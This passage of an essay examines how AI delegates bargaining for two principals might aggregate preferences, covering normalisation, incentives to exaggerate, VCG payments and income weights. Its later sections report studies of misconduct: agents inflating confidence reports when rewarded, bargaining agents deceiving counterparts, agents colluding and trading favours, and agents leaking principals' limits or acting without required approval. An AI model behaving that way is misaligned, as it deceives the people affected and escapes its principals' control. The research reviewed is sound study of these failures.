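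The first starts from someone who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no say. We can treat a list of four scores as a point in four-dimensional space and measure how far it lies from the nearest point where all four scores are equal. In the earlier example with outcomes A to D, Ben's point is at a distance of 1 and Ana's is at about 0.85. To give them equal say, we move both points to the same distance. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so this is variance normalisation.

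But if we measure distance by the largest gap between the two points, the same argument leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike. That is a reasonable mathematical preference, but it's hard to see why Ben should accept losing because of it.

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. If we add a tiny amount of weight to Ana's scale while knowing nothing about what everyone else wants, the chance that this tips the decision from one outcome to another is proportional to the gap between the two on her scale. Her gain if the decision tips is that same gap, so her expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of outcomes is twice the variance, so equal variances give everyone the same expected benefit from a little extra weight. If we equalise only the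 chance of tipping the decision and ignore the size of the gain, we get a different rule that uses the average gap without squaring it.

This is a better argument, but it depends on knowing nothing about the other side. Ana's delegate is facing Ben's, not a random crowd, so how often she gets her way depends on how her wishes overlap with his. The argument is more persuasive for a platform that must fix one rule in advance for thousands of principals.

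Critics of the original application say that nobody can be unfair to a moral theory, so there is no reason to give theories equal say. This objection matters less here because Ana is a person and can be treated unfairly. Still, the case for variance is not decisive. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by a collaborator on the same project, concludes that the search had in a sense failed because no method of normalising emerged as the clear winner.

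### Why the list of outcomes matters

Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome to X, Y and Z, in which a technician wipes the disk and takes the machine away. Call it W (it has nothing to do with the earlier outcome of that name). Ana would lose a year's work, so it is worth −90 to her, and it is worth 0 to Ben. Nobody would choose W, since Ana does better under any of the others and Ben does no worse. These are the range-normalised scores:

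| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 0 |

Z now wins, and Ben gets all ten hours. W has widened Ana's range from 10 to 100, which confines her preferences about the computer to the top tenth of her scale and raises k from 1.1 to 11.1. Variance and unit-sum normalisation switch to Z as well. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule make the same choice as before, because they disregard deals that leave someone worse off than no deal.

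One remedy is to set the scale using only Pareto-optimal outcomes, as the inefficiency measure in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) does. W then no longer affects the scale, and Y wins again. But a small change in rewards can undo this. If the technician would leave Ben a slightly faster machine after wiping the disk, W might be worth 9.1 to him, more than any other outcome. W would then be Pareto-optimal, and Z would win again.

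Variance and unit-sum normalisation also depend on how finely the list describes each outcome. In the example with A to D, suppose the list includes A twice, as "A, starting at noon" and "A, starting at one", and neither person cares about the difference. Ana's scores become 1, 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Under variance normalisation, B now totals 2.14 and each version of A totals 2.07, so listing Ana's favourite twice has made it lose to B. Giving the two versions half the weight each would undo this, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same outcome. Range normalisation avoids the problem because repeating an outcome doesn't change anyone's highest or lowest score.

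Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, trace the choice of list to two assumptions in Arrow's theorem. One is that preferences about unavailable options must not affect the choice. The other, which Arrow made only implicitly, is that removing an option must not change the ranking of the rest. Weakening the second leads to range normalisation over the options that are available now. Weakening the first leads to range normalisation over everything that could possibly be on offer. (Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people. Three outcomes are too few for Ana and Ben, but the eleven ways to divide ten hours are enough.)

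With the short list, small gains can outweigh a child's life, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce. Four healthy children each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child is dying, and only the second option includes the cure. If these are the only outcomes on the list, each child's scale gives 0 to the option that is worse for that child and 1 to the better one, so the option with the extra toys wins by 4 to 1. If the list also includes outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and the option with the cure wins.

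With two options, range, variance and unit-sum normalisation are all equivalent to majority voting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this can make a group's preferences cyclic. Suppose one person ranks three outcomes C, B, A, another ranks them A, C, B, and a third ranks them B, A, C. If the group compares the outcomes in pairs and renormalises for each pair, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

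### Who would draw up a fixed list

These problems favour using one wide list of options for every decision. Adding W to today's options would then change nothing, because the list would stay the same whether or not it already included W. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this approach, partly because it allows some decisions to matter more to a person than others. They suggest weighting each set of options by the probability of facing it, judged before any evidence comes in. They admit that this approach would be much harder to use in practice, because it is seldom clear where an option falls among everything that might happen.

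In some settings the list seems obvious. Peitler and Schlag consider a company that can charge either $20 for students and $35 for adults, or $30 for everyone. By a standard measure, consumers gain $82,500 in total under the single price and $71,250 under separate prices. Peitler and Schlag instead scale each group's gain from 0 (buying nothing) to 1 (buying at cost, which is zero in the example). Moving to the single price cuts the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices score higher overall if the groups are equal in size.

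By analogy, Ana and Ben could use every division of the ten hours and nothing else. That excludes W, which isn't about hours, but also everything that would show what the hours are for, as the short list did with the toys and the cure.

A longer list is easy to rig. Peitler and Schlag make this point about a related proposal, in which the set of relevant outcomes comes from outside the theory. They argue that a planner free to pick the set could justify almost any decision. Delegates have the same opportunity, because Ben's delegate gains if the list contains disasters for Ana, and vice versa. If one firm built both delegates, it could at least fix the list before knowing who would be bargaining. If two firms built them, a firm whose customers are mostly small sellers might want a different list from one that serves large buyers.

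The firms can't avoid the problem by each choosing its own list. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that parties who act separately but want to cooperate must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal result. Suppose Ana's delegate sets k at 1 and Ben's sets it at a third. Ana's delegate grants a favour that loses her 4 points and gives Ben 5. Ben's delegate grants one that loses him 6 and gives Ana 3, because it counts his 6 points as only 2 of hers. Each delegate has raised the total as it measures it, but Ana and Ben are both 1 point worse off.

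The platform where the delegates meet, a standards body or a regulator could impose one list, but it would have to decide how bad the worst outcome should be. A list that stops at losing an afternoon's work leaves out differences that matter. But if the list goes down to death, ten hours on a computer may take up a hundred-thousandth of Ana's range and a two-hundred-thousandth of Ben's. The delegates would have to estimate these tiny fractions from a short conversation, and the choice would depend on their ratio. Anthropic's book-trading agents got four in ten pairs backwards on a much easier task.

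### When one person has far more at stake

In the earlier case, Ana needs the computer to claim sickness benefit and Ben wants to edit his holiday videos. Their scores for X, Y and Z could stay as they were even if Ana couldn't pay her rent without the benefit. If we somehow knew that the difference between X and Z mattered fifty times as much to Ana as to Ben, we could count it as 50 for her and 1 for him. The totals would then be 50 for X, about 31 for Y and 1 for Z. Range normalisation counts the difference as 1 for each of them, which gives Y the highest total. With Y instead of X, Ana would lose 20 units and Ben would gain two-thirds of one.

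A wide list of outcomes corrects part of this error. If the list includes losing one's home, the benefit claim takes up a noticeable part of Ana's range, while the videos take up almost none of Ben's. This helps when Ben cares little about the computer compared with the rest of his life, but not when he cares less than Ana about everything, because both their ranges are 1 by definition. For the same reason, Jevons's mind that is a thousand times more sensitive gets the same scale as an ordinary one.

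A wide list can also create errors. If the list includes damnation, and Ana believes in hell but Ben doesn't, all her earthly concerns may take up only a tiny fraction of her range. Range normalisation would then give her almost no say over the computer because of an unrelated belief.

Defenders of normalisation can reply that they never meant to measure well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several claims that someone who normalises might be making. The strongest is that everyone's range or variance really is the same, and nothing in the formulas supports that. A more modest claim is that people differ, but that it would be unfair to let someone with very strong preferences dominate every decision. Or there may be no fact about how people compare, in which case a common scale is a device for reaching an equitable agreement. Similarly, giving each citizen one vote doesn't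 imply that they all care equally about the result.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, reach a similar view through the mathematics of measurement. They show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash's product can all be written as sums of utilities in a common unit, and that they differ only in which unit they use. (Taking logarithms turns Nash's product into a sum.) They don't claim that any of these units measures what people actually feel, and they hold that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations.

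Giving each person an equal say is a respectable reason to use range normalisation, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the sum rule was supposed to deliver. If the delegates choose Y this way, they can tell Ana that they gave her preferences as much weight as Ben's, but not that Y does the most good. A person facing eviction may also not find equal weight fair.

The principle looks better over a series of decisions. Suppose Ana and Ben each need the whole machine on both Monday and Tuesday. On their own scales, Monday is worth 9 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and Tuesday is worth 1 to Ana and 6 to Ben. If the delegates normalise each day separately, both days are ties. If they normalise over the two days together, Monday is worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.33 to Ben, and Tuesday is worth 0.1 to Ana and 0.67 to Ben. Ana gets Monday and Ben gets Tuesday, because each has the same total influence and uses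 more of it on the day that matters more to them.

But Ben still gets Tuesday even if he cares little about either day, and his scores won't show how little he cares. To account for this, the delegates would need to learn how much each principal has at stake from evidence that neither side can easily inflate.

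## Differing stakes and the incentive to exaggerate them

A person's stakes in a decision are how much their well-being depends on which outcome is chosen. Ana's stakes are high if she keeps her flat under X and loses it under Z, while Ben's are low if his life goes much the same with or without the computer. Range normalisation is designed to ignore these differences. A platform that wants to take them into account could ask each delegate how high its principal's stakes are, but each delegate has a reason to exaggerate its principal's loss.

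### What stakes are not

Stakes differ from strength of desire. Ben may long for an evening of video editing while Ana dreads filling in her benefit claim, yet Ana may have far more to lose. Stakes also differ from urgency, which concerns timing. Renewing a library book can be urgent but trivial, and a choice between two medical treatments can wait a month even though it matters far more.

"Need" usually refers to basics such as health, food and housing. A violinist who wants to record an audition doesn't need the computer in that sense, but her career may depend on it.

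A person's bargaining power can even rise when their stakes fall. When the office offered to rent Ana another machine if the talks failed, she had less to lose by not getting the shared one, but Nash's rule gave her more of it.

Suppose Ben wants the computer for a hobby project, and Ana has to analyse her own medical scans before her doctors meet tomorrow. Almost everyone would say Ana has more at stake, but that depends on what she would lose by missing her turn, not on the deadline itself. If the hospital will run the same analysis anyway, she loses nothing, even with the same deadline. If the scans are from a patient of hers, most of the harm would fall on the patient, who has no delegate in the talks.

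Suppose Ana has had very little for years and has learned not to want more. Asked how much the computer matters to her, she says that an hour would be nice. Her delegate reports this accurately, and a rule that relies on such reports gives her an hour. Amartya Sen used cases like this to argue against measuring well-being by how satisfied people are. If well-being consists of health, income and what a person is able to do, her stakes are high and her honest report understates them, but if it consists of getting what one wants, the report may be right. Honest delegates can't settle this case because people disagree about what well-being is.

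Even if we know someone's stakes, we may not know what they are owed. Suppose Ben has trained himself to enjoy only films edited at the highest resolution, which takes all ten hours, and anything less makes him miserable. His stakes may really be high, at least if misery counts, but many people would deny that this entitles him to more of the machine. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that fairness doesn't require giving extra resources to people who have cultivated expensive tastes. G. A. Cohen replied that it depends on whether the person could have avoided acquiring the taste.

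### How exaggeration pays

Suppose the platform adds up the delegates' reports and picks the option with the highest total. Ana's delegate reports 10, 6 and 0 for X, Y and Z. If Ben's delegate honestly reports 0, 6 and 9, Y wins with 12. If it reports 0, 6 and 90 instead, Z wins. Ben then gets an outcome worth 9 to him rather than 6, and Ana drops from 6 to 0.

| Report for Ben | Sums for X, Y, Z | Sum rule picks | Range-normalised totals | Range rule picks |
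|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 9 (honest) | 10, 12, 9 | Y | 1, 1.27, 1 | Y |
| 0, 60, 90 | 10, 66, 90 | Z | 1, 1.27, 1 | Y |
| 0, 6, 90 | 10, 12, 90 | Z | 1, 0.67, 1 | X or Z |
| 0, 0, 9 | 10, 6, 9 | X | 1, 0.6, 1 | X or Z |

Under range normalisation, multiplying all of Ben's scores by ten has no effect. But the report of 0, 6 and 90 makes Y look almost worthless to him compared with Z, and normalisation doesn't correct that. His delegate can do the same thing more simply by reporting Y as 0. Any score for Y below 3.6 out of 9 eliminates the even split.

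X and Z then tie. If the platform breaks ties in Ben's favour, he gets all ten hours. If it tosses a coin, he gets 4.5 on average, which is less than the 6 he would get by being honest. This lie is therefore riskier than the lie about size, and it benefits him only if his chance of winning the tie is above two-thirds.

Bargaining rules that need no common scale are also vulnerable to lies. Under Nash's rule, Ana's delegate could raise her score from 6 to 7.5 by inventing the rental.

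When both delegates exaggerate, both principals can lose. If the platform adds up scores but caps them at 100, Ana's delegate will put X at 100 and Ben's will put Z at 100. The result is a coin toss between X and Z, which Ana and Ben both like less than Y. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which five AI agents share a server. Each serves its users better by requesting more computing power, but if the requests exceed a threshold, the server cuts everyone's allocation.

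Language models inflate their reports when high reports are rewarded. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents state how confident they were, from 0 to 1, that their contribution to a task was relevant. When the researchers told the agents that high reports would get them selected, average stated confidence rose by 0.218, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. These reports were about confidence rather than stakes, but the incentive to exaggerate is the same.

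AI agents can learn to deceive even when developers don't reward deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents that did better for themselves also tended to deceive more, even when their training rewarded only the bargaining result. But better results don't always go with more deception. In the negotiations studied in *PieArena* (2026), Grok 4 got competitive results with a lie rate of about 11 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

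### Why no choice rule removes the problem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that a rule that always picks a single winner from people's reported rankings must generally either let one particular person decide or sometimes give someone a reason to lie. This holds whenever there are at least three outcomes, people may rank them in any order, and each outcome wins under some set of reports.

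The theorem is about rankings, but asking for scores doesn't help. Suppose Ben's true scores for three options might be either 0, 6 and 9 or 0, 1 and 9, which put the options in the same order. If the two reports led to different winners, Ben would prefer the same one of those winners in both cases. He would then always submit the report that produced it, which in one case would be a lie. A rule that is safe against lies must therefore pick the same winner for both reports, so its choice can't depend on how much Ben cares.

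This is especially restrictive for Ana and Ben, because everyone knows that each of them wants more hours. Their rankings never change, so any safe rule that picks a single outcome must always pick the same one, such as Y. Letting a coin decide who chooses is also safe, but it leads to the same unattractive toss between X and Z.

It is easier to get people to report honestly when they are asked narrower questions. *Credit Fairness* (2026) proposes a rule for repeatedly sharing a pool of resources and proves that users can't increase their benefit in the current round by misreporting their demand. But demand is how much of the resource someone can use, which is a poor measure of how much their life depends on it.

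### Paying for the loss one causes

One way around the theorem is to charge people money for the influence of their reports. The simplest example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each person submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the computer is worth $40 to Ana and $25 to Ben for the evening. If both bid honestly, Ana wins and pays $25. Ben could win by bidding $50, but he would pay $40 for something worth $25 to him. Ana can't lower her price by bidding less, because her bid affects only whether she wins.

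In the 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to choices among any set of outcomes. The resulting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

Treat the scores for X, Y and Z as dollar values. On honest reports, Y wins with a total of $12. Without Ben, Ana would have had X, worth $10 to her, and with him she has Y, worth $6, so he pays $4. By the same reasoning, Ana pays $3, because without her Ben would have had $9 instead of $6. His earlier lies no longer pay:

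| Report for Ben | Outcome | Ben pays | His true value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 9 (honest) | Y | $4 | $2 |
| 0, 6, 90 | Z | $10 | −$1 |
| 0, 0, 9 | X | $0 | $0 |

No lie can leave Ben better off than honesty, for a reason that applies beyond this example. After paying, he is left with his true value for the chosen outcome, plus Ana's reported value for it, minus the $10 that she could have had without him. His report can't change the $10, and if he is honest, the mechanism picks the outcome that makes the sum of the two values as large as possible.

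Keeping the reports honest is expensive, since Ana and Ben pay $7 in total for an outcome worth $12 to them. The money has to go to someone else, such as the office, because returning each person's own payment would bring back the incentive to lie.

The mechanism also fails if the delegates collude. If both report that Y is worth $100, Y still wins, but each person appears to lose nothing from the other's presence, so neither pays. Ana and Ben end up with $6 each instead of $3 and $2.

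The guarantee of honesty assumes that each person's gain is the value of the outcome minus the payment, and that they can afford to pay. Calling the result the best overall requires a much stronger assumption, that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If Ana is about to be evicted and has $5 in the bank, a bid in dollars can't express how much she stands to lose.

### Whether language models report honestly under these rules

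An AI delegate may misstate a value even when honesty is the best strategy, as it is in a second-price auction. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such auctions among three agents whose values for the item were 40, 65 and 90. They tested two models from Meta's Llama family, with 30 auctions each. With one model, the agent with the highest value bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With the other, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. That agent won every auction with both models, so the difference can't be seen from the winners alone.

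*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied auctions in which three bidders had random values between $0 and $49. Four older models bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3). These are mistakes rather than exaggeration, since a low bid can only hurt the bidder's own principal. The models' average errors fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 in an equivalent auction where the price rose step by step and they decided at each price whether to stay in.

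Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, missed their true values by only 3 cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many cases it had given the correct answer for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 was unaffected. A platform can't assume that a rule will produce honest reports until it has tested the exact wording with the models that will use it.

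In a matching market, where each participant cares only about its own partner or place, some rules make honesty safe for at least one side without using payments. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets such as school admissions, with five applicants, five places and 100 trials per setting. Under two of these rules, the applicants' agents gave their true rankings close to 100 per cent of the time in most settings. Under a third, top trading cycles, Gemini's rate was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Both models often misreported under the Boston rule, which rewards lying. The models therefore responded to incentives, though not perfectly. They reported only rankings, which don't show how much each applicant had at stake.

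Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing a way to reduce exaggeration. They first rewarded agents for accurate confidence as well as for being selected. Confidence inflation fell to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Under their scoring rule, the penalty grows with the square of the overstatement, so overstating confidence by 0.1 brings a penalty of only 0.01 at the standard weight, while being selected earns the whole prize.

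They then cancelled out the benefit of being selected, added a VCG-style charge and checked some answers at random. The agents also had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. The average gap between report and belief was 0.014, compared with 0.325 when agents had the same tool but only the accuracy reward. Without the VCG-style charge, the gap was even smaller, at 0.007, so cancelling the benefit of selection seems to account for most of the improvement. This remedy has limited use for stakes, because a platform can check later whether an answer was relevant, but not how much an evening's editing mattered to Ben.

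In these auction experiments, the researchers also told each agent what the item was worth. A real delegate has to learn this from its principal, who might be tempted to lie. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that a principal does best by being honest with its delegate exactly when no false report would lead the delegate to take a better action for the principal than it takes when told the truth. If Ana's delegate bids whatever value she states, she should be honest with it in a second-price auction, but understate her value in an auction where winners pay their own bids. All five models that Dube tested under a second-price rule bid the value they were told, up to the highest bid allowed.

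Most of this evidence comes from one-off decisions, and *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) states the second-price guarantee only for agents that consider only the current transaction. Delegates that meet repeatedly may trade favours. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks, private deadlines and 1,000 credits each to bid for time on one shared machine. The agents could also argue their case and send private messages. Although their instructions made bids the main criterion, recent models built alliances and repaid favours. Agents based on the model GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27 per cent of rounds when they could remember earlier ones, and in none when they couldn't. Delegates would need remembered favours and private messages like these to collude against a VCG mechanism, though *SCARCE* did not use one.

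Bids were also an unreliable sign of urgency. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid 101 credits on average, while agents with more time bid 46. By the third task, those close to their deadlines bid 70 and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agents close to their deadlines had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish. So a low bid can come from someone who cares a great deal about using the machine but has given up on getting enough of it.

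### Evidence other than the delegate's word

A platform could ask for records instead. A letter from the benefits office can show that Ana's claim is due tomorrow, and a rent notice can show what happens if she misses it. Records would also help the person who has learned to ask for little, because they don't depend on how strongly she makes her case.

Checking every claim would take a lot of work, but random checks can deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Ben gains 3 points if a lie gets him Z instead of Y. If the platform checks one claim in ten, being caught must leave him more than 27 points worse off than honesty would, since 0.9 × 3 equals 0.1 × 27. Losing his usual five hours on the next five evenings, at 6 points each, would be enough. This calculation uses only Ben's own scale.

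Sharing records can reduce a person's privacy and sometimes weaken their bargaining position. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that negotiated for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, bills and sales. The other side followed a script and conceded more when the agent produced evidence the script recognised, such as a receipt. A simple rule-based agent that shared this evidence but kept the person's limit secret secured 70 per cent of the available gain on average. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut this to zero. The script was deliberately designed to exploit such disclosures, and Liu notes that today's language models often fail to do so. However, the 17 language models tested revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. In 2 to 23 per cent, they accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval.

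Ana's letter is evidence of her stakes, but it also exposes her bargaining limit. An arbitrator who weighs stakes would treat it as a reason to give her more time. Ben's delegate could treat it as proof that she has to accept a deal, and offer her the bare minimum. The letter also reveals that she is ill and short of money, which Ben, a colleague, has no right to know.

A neutral checker could read the letter and tell the other side only that Ana has a verified deadline and that her income depends on it. Ben would have to trust the checker, and Ana would have to trust it with her medical history. People who can't document their hardship would still be at a disadvantage. Some facts are also easy to create. If a verified deadline gets someone computer time, Ben has a reason to leave his own work until the night before it is due.

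## Differing wealth and money as a common scale

Money is a convenient scale for delegates, partly because exaggerating a bid is risky. Ben loses nothing by inventing a deadline, but if he bids $100 he may have to pay it. A dollar also buys the same things whoever spends it, and delegates that buy and sell already use money as their scale. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money they would give up to get it, and a delegate can estimate this from what its principal has bought or turned down before.

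But a dollar doesn't matter equally to everyone. Suppose Ana earns $200,000 a year and would pay up to $300 for all ten hours on the computer, while Ben earns $20,000 and would pay up to $60. If the office gives the hours to whoever would pay more, Ana gets them. We can't tell from the two figures whether she needs them more or has more money to spare.

### Why total willingness to pay might matter

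In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to rescue economic advice from Robbins's objection that nobody can show scientifically that one person gains more than another loses. They proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers. Suppose Ben has the computer and the office is thinking of giving it to Ana. She would gain something worth $300 to her, and he would lose something worth $60 to him. If she paid him $100, both would end up better off. The argument has three premises:

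1. Willingness to pay measures each person's gain or loss in money.
2. If the gains add up to more than the losses, the winners could pay the losers enough to make up for their losses and still come out ahead.
3. A change that makes everyone better off is an improvement.

These premises show only that moving the computer to Ana and paying Ben would be an improvement. The Kaldor–Hicks test approves the move even if she pays him nothing, which requires a fourth premise, that possible compensation is enough. Kaldor regarded actual payment as a political question. But if Ana keeps her $300 benefit and Ben loses his evening unpaid, we again have to weigh her gain against his loss, and adding up dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to both.

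The first premise also requires the office to choose, when nobody owns the computer hours, whether to ask what people would pay for them or what they would accept to give them up. Ben would pay no more than $60 because he has little money to spare, but if he already owned the hours, he might refuse to sell them for less than $350. Ana then couldn't compensate him out of her $300. If she owned the hours instead, he couldn't buy them with his $60. The test would therefore leave the hours with whoever had them first.

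None of this is a problem for a voluntary sale. If the office gave Ana and Ben five hours each and let their delegates trade, Ana might buy Ben's hours, but Ben would sell only if he preferred the money. The fourth premise matters when a platform picks a winner and the loser gets nothing.

### How fast the value of money falls

Most economists think that an extra dollar matters less to someone the more they already have. A common formula sets the value of an extra dollar at

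income^−η,

where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how fast that value falls. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of a dollar to them, so an extra 1 per cent of income is worth the same to rich and poor. Economists call η the elasticity of the marginal utility of income.

For small sums, people are willing to pay roughly the benefit they expect divided by the value of a dollar to them. Multiplying their bid by the value of a dollar recovers the benefit. Ben's income is a tenth of Ana's, so each of his dollars counts for 10^η of hers:

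| η | Ben's $60 in Ana's dollars | Larger claim (Ana's is $300) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | Ana's, by five to one |
| 0.5 | $190 | Ana's |
| 0.70 | $300 | Equal |
| 1 | $600 | Ben's, by two to one |
| 1.3 | $1,197 | Ben's, by four to one |
| 1.4 | $1,507 | Ben's, by five to one |

The claims are equal when 10^η = 5, so η is about 0.70. The difference in income then accounts for the whole difference between the bids. When η is 1, the comparison depends on the share of income each person would give up, which is 0.15 per cent for Ana and 0.3 per cent for Ben.

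Weighting dollars in this way is meant to measure Ana's and Ben's benefits in the same unit. The sum rule then counts those benefits equally, without giving Ben's well-being priority over Ana's. Someone who thinks benefits to badly off people matter more would have to add a further weight.

### The weights that governments choose

Governments face the same problem when a new road or safety rule helps some people and costs others money. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, uses this weight for a group's gains and losses:

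(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

A pound for a group with half the national median income therefore counts as about £2.46, and a pound for a group with twice the median counts as about 41p. Analysts must first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, because the same income goes less far for a family of four than for one person. They must also show the unweighted result next to the weighted one, so that decision-makers can see how much difference the weights make.

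The exponent comes from a review of international evidence, but the British government doesn't use that value everywhere. Analysts give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because people are likely to be richer by then. For this purpose, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the exponent at 1.0, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Ben wins at any of these values, but his claim is twice Ana's at 1.0 and about six times hers at 1.5.

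Weights also have to be applied to the people who end up with the benefit. If a new bus route serves a poor district and landlords respond by raising rents, some of the gain goes to the landlords. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) examines how benefits can pass into other markets in this way. The same could happen if a platform gave Ben cheap computer time and the wealthy client he rendered videos for then paid him less.

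The United States briefly adopted similar weights. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guide to analysing them. It let agencies use the British formula with an exponent of 1.4 if they also reported the traditional result, in which every dollar counts equally. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to do so and brought back the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but doesn't provide weights.

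*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) likewise replaced the 2023 text of a companion guide on federal programmes with the 1992 version. The White House list of budget memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no new version of Circular A-4 since then. Only the British weights therefore remain in force, although the evidence on how much a dollar matters is much the same in both countries.

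### How good the evidence is

OMB combined 1,636 estimates from 158 British and American studies to get its figure. Some studies infer η from the risks people take with money or how they spread their spending over time. Others use how people's work responds to pay, how reported happiness rises with income, or how much more people will pay to reduce their risk of dying when they are richer. The combined estimate was 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4. Using only the American studies gave 1.42, and leaving out the evidence on the risk of dying gave 1.50. A separate analysis of mostly the same studies produced figures from 1.6 to 1.8.

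All these figures are far above 0.70, so disagreements about the exact value don't change the result for Ana and Ben. But if Ana would pay $1,500 instead of $300, the claims would be almost equal at 1.4, and who gets the computer could depend on which study is used.

A more basic objection is that much of this evidence concerns choices within one person's life. Ana's attitude to gambles can show how much less she would value a dollar if she grew richer. But to conclude that Ben's dollar is worth 25 of hers, we have to assume that he would value money as she does if he had her income. Opponents of the weights raised this point during OMB's public consultation, and one cited Robbins. OMB replied that we should assume people are similar unless there is evidence against it. It also insisted that estimating welfare this way is a factual exercise, which Robbins would have disputed.

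OMB argued more convincingly that the traditional method also compares people's gains and losses. Adding up unweighted dollars sets η at 0, and one of OMB's reviewers knew of no evidence for that figure. American agencies have long departed from the traditional method when they value lives. Rich people will pay more than poor people to avoid a small risk of death, but agencies apply one average figure to everyone. OMB pointed out that this has much the same effect as income weights.

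The public policy researcher Daniel Acland offered another defence in his comments to OMB, arguing that weights require rich and poor people to be similar only on average. That is a good defence of weights for a national regulation, and perhaps for a platform that serves thousands of people. It doesn't help much when a decision affects only Ana and Ben, because an error about one of them can't be averaged out across other people.

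Annual income may also be the wrong measure. Ben could be a medical student who will be earning more than Ana in ten years, or a retired man with $20,000 a year and a house worth $2 million. OMB accepted that lifetime income would often be more informative, but it used annual income because that is what most surveys record.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Even someone who accepts that Ben's $60 represents a larger benefit may not want the platform to take this into account. Suppose the platform uses weights that give Ben the computer. Both he and Ana would be better off if she got it and the tax system moved $100 from her to him. She would be $200 ahead, and he would have $100 instead of computer hours worth $60 to him.

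Kaplow and Shavell (1993) make a general version of this argument about legal rules in *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax*. They argue that a legal rule favouring the poor discourages work, just as income tax does, because people who earn more do worse under it. Such a rule also distorts the behaviour it regulates. They conclude that replacing it with an efficient rule, and adjusting income tax to match, could make everyone better off.

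The same reasoning applies to a platform that weights bids. If Ana knows that a pay rise will lower her chance of getting the computer, a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment, each weighting acts like a small extra tax on her pay. The platform also gives the hours to someone who would have preferred $100.

An obvious objection to relying on taxes is that nobody will change the tax system because Ben lost the computer. OMB thought governments were unlikely to come close to fully compensating people who lose from regulations. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) adds a psychological reason. It reports that many people are reluctant to redistribute through taxes and cash payments but willing to do it by providing necessities such as transport, food and housing. If this is right, insisting on taxes alone will often mean less redistribution, and Ben will get neither the hours nor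 the $100.

Defenders of efficiency can reply that small losses tend to cancel out, since Ben may lose today and win tomorrow. This is less likely when willingness to pay decides every case, because income affects all of a person's bids. In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow calls efficient policies "rich-biased" when they systematically give more to the rich, and argues that the rich often don't have to pay for their larger share.

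*A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* objects that such criticism usually ignores where the money comes from. On this view, it makes little sense to call a policy biased for serving the rich if the rich pay for it. Whether this applies to the office depends on whether Ana pays and how the money is used. If she buys the hours at auction and the office spends the money on a second machine for everyone, Ben gets something in return. If the platform asks each delegate for a dollar figure and gives the computer to the person with the highest one, Ana wins because she is rich, without paying anything.

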